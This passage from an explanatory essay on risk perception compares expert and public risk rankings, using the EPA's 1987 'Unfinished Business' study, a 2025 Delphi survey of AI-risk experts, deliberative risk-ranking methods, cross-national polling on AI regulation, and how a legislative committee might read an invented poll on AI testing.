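The two sides also differ over whether careful thinking would help. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan recalls that Sunstein blamed conflict over risk on quick, intuitive judgments and trusted expert agencies to reason more deliberately. Kahan traces his later work on "motivated numeracy" to that debate. In one experiment, he and his colleagues found that people who were better with numbers were more politically divided in how they interpreted data on gun control. Skill at reasoning may help people defend what they already believe, which is a reason to doubt that expertise alone removes bias, though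 the participants were members of the public and not regulators.

### The EPA's comparison of experts and the public

In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested how well its priorities matched the risks. For the report *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 EPA managers and experts spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately by cancer risk, other health risks, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damage to buildings.

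In an article published by EPA (1987), Frederick Allen, who had served on the task force, set its rankings beside polls from 1984 to 1986:

| Problem | Public's ranking of 15 problems | EPA experts' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical or hazardous waste | 1st | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3rd | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Pesticides on food | 7th | High to medium |
| Indoor air pollution | 10th | High for health |
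| Global warming | 15th | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health |

The EPA's actual priorities were closer to the public's ranking than to its own experts'.

Of the risks in the table, global warming best supports Breyer and Sunstein. The public ranked it last, but the experts saw that it could affect the entire world. Allen thought people found it hard to imagine, had heard little about it and had nobody obvious to blame. A government that waited for public alarm would have started late. A distant and unfamiliar danger from AI can also be serious even if voters rank it below everything else.

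Hazardous waste is harder to interpret. The experts ranked it fairly low because few people lived close enough to a site to be harmed. The public seems to have known this, since 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem in the polls, but only 16% thought toxic waste was near enough to their homes to threaten their own health. Many people must have been worried about other communities. They may have misjudged the national risk, or they may have thought it wrong to poison a few people for everyone's convenience.

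Allen wrote that the experts and the public had answered "somewhat different questions". *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987) confirms that the task force deliberately left out whether a risk was voluntary, whether it was fairly distributed and whether the activity causing it had benefits. Slovic would say that the task force had excluded the things the public cared about.

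Morgenstern, who directed the EPA's policy analysis office, admits that the experts relied on judgment more than the project's organisers had expected. For hazardous air pollutants, the task force had good data on about 30 chemicals and little or none on hundreds or thousands of others. Allen and Morgenstern also interpreted the ranking differently. Allen listed chemical accidents among the problems that worried the public more than the experts, while Morgenstern listed them among the high risks that the agency was neglecting.

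Morgenstern also explains why a gap between risk and spending isn't necessarily a mistake. The experts judged the risks that remained with existing controls in place, so some problems looked small because the EPA was already spending heavily on them. Similarly, if AI companies' safeguards stop most people from getting help with biological weapons, an expert might rate the remaining risk as low, and a careless reader might conclude that the safeguards are unnecessary.

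The task force didn't study what it would cost to reduce each risk, either, but campaigners later used its report to argue that every environmental protection should have to pass a cost-benefit test. EPA Journal (1991) reported that William Reilly, the EPA's head, had launched a national debate on whether science should set the agency's priorities.

### When the experts disagree

The EPA's experts agreed on a ranking, but AI experts have found that harder. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

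The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk in their own area of knowledge, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody adopted new safeguards, and again assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective steps. Every expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most.

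| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new safeguards | Chance with practical safeguards | Experts naming it in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 21.6% or less |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
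| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 21.6% or less |

These five risks have the highest average severity, but only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. Experts' choices of top concerns also varied widely. If each expert had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them. Experts chose weapons and cyberattacks about twice that often, but 73% left them out of their top three.

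The survey's definition of "catastrophic" is also broad, covering more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to such things as democracy. If AI put two million people out of work for a year and each lost $50,000 in pay, the losses would total $100 billion. A 20% chance of catastrophic harm in this survey is therefore not a 20% chance of mass death or extinction.

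The answer format may have raised the numbers too. An expert with no idea how bad a risk was might divide the points evenly, putting 20% on "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues warn that the averages summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. They add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that experts rated only their own specialities, which they may consider especially dangerous.

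An official who wanted to defer to these experts would still have to choose between two rankings. Weapons and cyberattacks were the experts' top concerns, but they thought practical safeguards would help most with dangerous capabilities and competitive races, lowering the chance of catastrophic harm by about 10 percentage points for each. That comparison is rough because the survey didn't specify the safeguards, and the experts may have imagined different ones. Like the EPA's task force, Saeri and colleagues didn't measure what it would cost to reduce each risk.

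Deferring to experts makes more sense on questions of fact than on questions of values. Saeri and colleagues point out that disagreement about who is exposed to a risk is largely factual, so better evidence could reduce it. Disagreement about who should be responsible for preventing harm is largely about values. Knowing how a model works gives someone no special authority on whether its developer, the company that rents out the computers, or the taxpayer should pay for safety.

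### Giving the public time to think

The public's answers would deserve more weight if people had studied the risks first. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a way to arrange this. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, observed that earlier ranking exercises had described risks in inconsistent ways, and that nobody had checked whether the results were valid or repeatable. Their method has four main steps:

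1. Specialists define the risks and sort them into categories.
2. They identify the qualities that matter for comparing the risks, such as expected deaths or how well science understands the danger.
3. They describe each risk on a summary sheet with a standard layout.
4. Laypeople or other participants study the sheets and rank the risks, both individually and in groups.

Participants rank the risks in two ways. In the "holistic" procedure, they put whole risks in order. In the "multiattribute" procedure, they say how much each quality matters to them, and the researchers calculate the resulting ranking. Suppose Ruth ranks three AI risks. The sheets list a score from 0 to 10 for each quality, and she gives 50% of the weight to yearly harm, 20% to the worst case and 30% to people's lack of control.

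| | Yearly harm | Worst case | Lack of control | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2 | 10 | 9 | 5.7 |
| Job loss | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Fraud | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5.1 |

Ruth put job loss first, fraud second and catastrophe last when she ranked the risks as wholes, but her weights put catastrophe first. She might decide that she had overlooked how little control anyone has over a catastrophe, or that she had given control too much weight. Either way, an official would learn more from her final ranking than from her first, because she would have noticed the conflict and resolved it.

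In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) had 218 risk managers use the method to rank health and safety risks at a fictitious school. The two procedures gave reasonably consistent results, and participants' rankings were similar even when they disagreed about how much each quality mattered. That is encouraging for a committee that must agree on a ranking despite its members' different values. However, risk managers are used to comparing dangers, and the school's risks were probably much easier to describe than AI catastrophe.

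Others have adapted the method. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a trial in China in which five groups of eight or nine people ranked ten environmental hazards. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security compared cross-border threats as different as terrorism, smuggling and invasive species.

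In an informal survey in Vermont, people worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses. A committee of citizens who spent a year comparing the state's environmental risks ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the highest and drinking water in the middle. The committee and the survey involved different people, so the year of study may not explain the whole difference. But the committee was closer to the EPA's experts on indoor air, which suggests that the survey ranking was partly due to missing information.

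A deliberative poll can measure changes of opinion more directly. The pollster surveys a random sample, gives them balanced information, lets them discuss it in small groups and question specialists, and then surveys them again. The pollster also surveys a similar comparison group that receives no information, to see how much opinion would have changed anyway. The surveys at the Harvard talk on AI extinction had neither a random sample nor a comparison group.

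Whoever designs a deliberation still influences it. The specialists who write the summary sheets decide whether to count catastrophe as one risk or five, and whether to include "consent" among the qualities listed for each risk. For AI, the sheets would also have to report that experts disagree widely about the probability of extinction. If the sheets gave only an average, participants would mistake it for an established fact.

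### A choice between kinds of regulation

Pollsters can also ask people to choose between policies, which is closer to what legislators do. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between two invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal favoured safety or innovation, put government or technology firms in charge, and operated nationally or internationally.

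On average, people chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that favoured innovation. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. People favoured safety whether the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing or war.

The 12-point difference understates how often respondents chose safety over the other objective when the two were paired. If the researchers assigned the features independently, about half of the pairs would have had the same objective on both sides. All of the difference would then come from the other half, where respondents would have chosen safety by about 24 points, or 62% to 38%.

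Even 62% doesn't prove that most people prefer safety, because the result depends on both how many people hold a preference and how strongly they hold it. Suppose that 40 people out of 100 always choose safety. The other 60 slightly prefer innovation, but care more about who makes the rules and at what level, and their views on those two features are evenly split. In the quarter of contests where the proposals match on both of those features, these 60 people choose innovation. In the other three-quarters, they choose safety half the time. Safety then wins 62.5% of contests (40 + 60 × 0.75 × 0.5), even though most people prefer innovation.

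The real public probably isn't like that, since so many polls find that majorities want AI to slow down. But Lundgren and Tallberg's claim that American policy is out of step with its citizens is better supported on safety than on international rules, where Americans had no clear preference. In China, the preference for safety was small enough that it could be due to chance. The proposals also didn't specify trade-offs, so people didn't have to say how much innovation they would give up.

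Two of the results bear on the dispute between Sunstein and his critics. People on the left and right had similar preferences about how to regulate AI, which counts against the idea that these preferences mainly express political identity. This evidence is modest, because "left" means different things across the seven countries and cultural worldviews aren't the same as ideology. People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else did. Senior officials tend to come from this group, so handing decisions to them might change the values that guide the law as well as the facts.

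### Reading a poll for a legislative committee

Suppose that a state legislature's technology committee is considering a bill to require independent tests of the most powerful AI models. It could also hold hearings, publish information for the public, or pay for a state testing office. It receives this invented poll of 1,500 adults, drawn from a good probability sample:

| Measure | Result | What it justifies | What it doesn't justify |
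|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 72% at least somewhat concerned about AI catastrophe, 28% very concerned | Investigating | Any particular law |
| Likelihood | Median answer of 5% for extinction this century | Explaining | A cost-benefit calculation based on 5% |
| Priority | 3% put AI in their top two issues. On average, people gave AI safety $4 out of $100 of new spending | Caution about taking money from other services | Refusing all funding |
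| Policy support | 74% support the bill. With arguments from both sides and an estimate of its cost, 61% support it and 27% oppose it | Legislating along these lines | The details of the bill |

The policy signal, meaning what the committee takes a result to say about what the public wants done, should be different for each row.

The finding that 72% are concerned is a good reason to hold hearings. Committee members could ask specialists how serious the danger is and ask residents what they have in mind, since some will be thinking of consent and others of a film. The poll figure doesn't measure what people would accept to reduce the danger. If only 20% had been concerned, the committee would still need to hear from specialists, as the EPA's experience with global warming suggests.

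The committee shouldn't use the 5% as an estimate of how likely the risk is, because people might have given a far lower number if the pollster had asked for odds. The poll results could still justify a public information campaign, particularly if many people gave 50% and wrote that they had no idea. That campaign should explain why specialists disagree. Telling people to worry less would require better evidence that the risk is small.

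If the state divided $50 million of new money the way the public would on average, AI safety would get $2 million. A $3 million testing office would therefore cost slightly more than people would choose to spend, and taking the money from hospitals would probably be unpopular. But that doesn't show that the office would be a bad use of the money. States pay for dam inspections, which hardly anyone would name as a top issue, because a collapse would cost far more. Whether to fund the office depends on what the tests could prevent, which the committee has to learn from specialists.

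Each version of the policy question went to a random half of the sample, and the 13-point drop in support has a margin of error of about 4.7 points, so the arguments and the cost almost certainly reduced support. The 61% is the better guide to how the bill would fare in a public debate, and a 34-point lead after respondents heard both sides is a fair democratic reason to pass a law of this kind. That lead is consistent with the low priority voters give the issue, because they can approve of a testing law without wanting to give up anything else for it.

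The lead isn't evidence that the tests would work. It also can't settle which models the law should cover or whether the maximum fine should be $1 million or $10 million, since the poll question mentioned neither. To set the fine, members would need to know what the tests cost, because a company would have a good reason to skip $5 million of testing if the fine were only $1 million.
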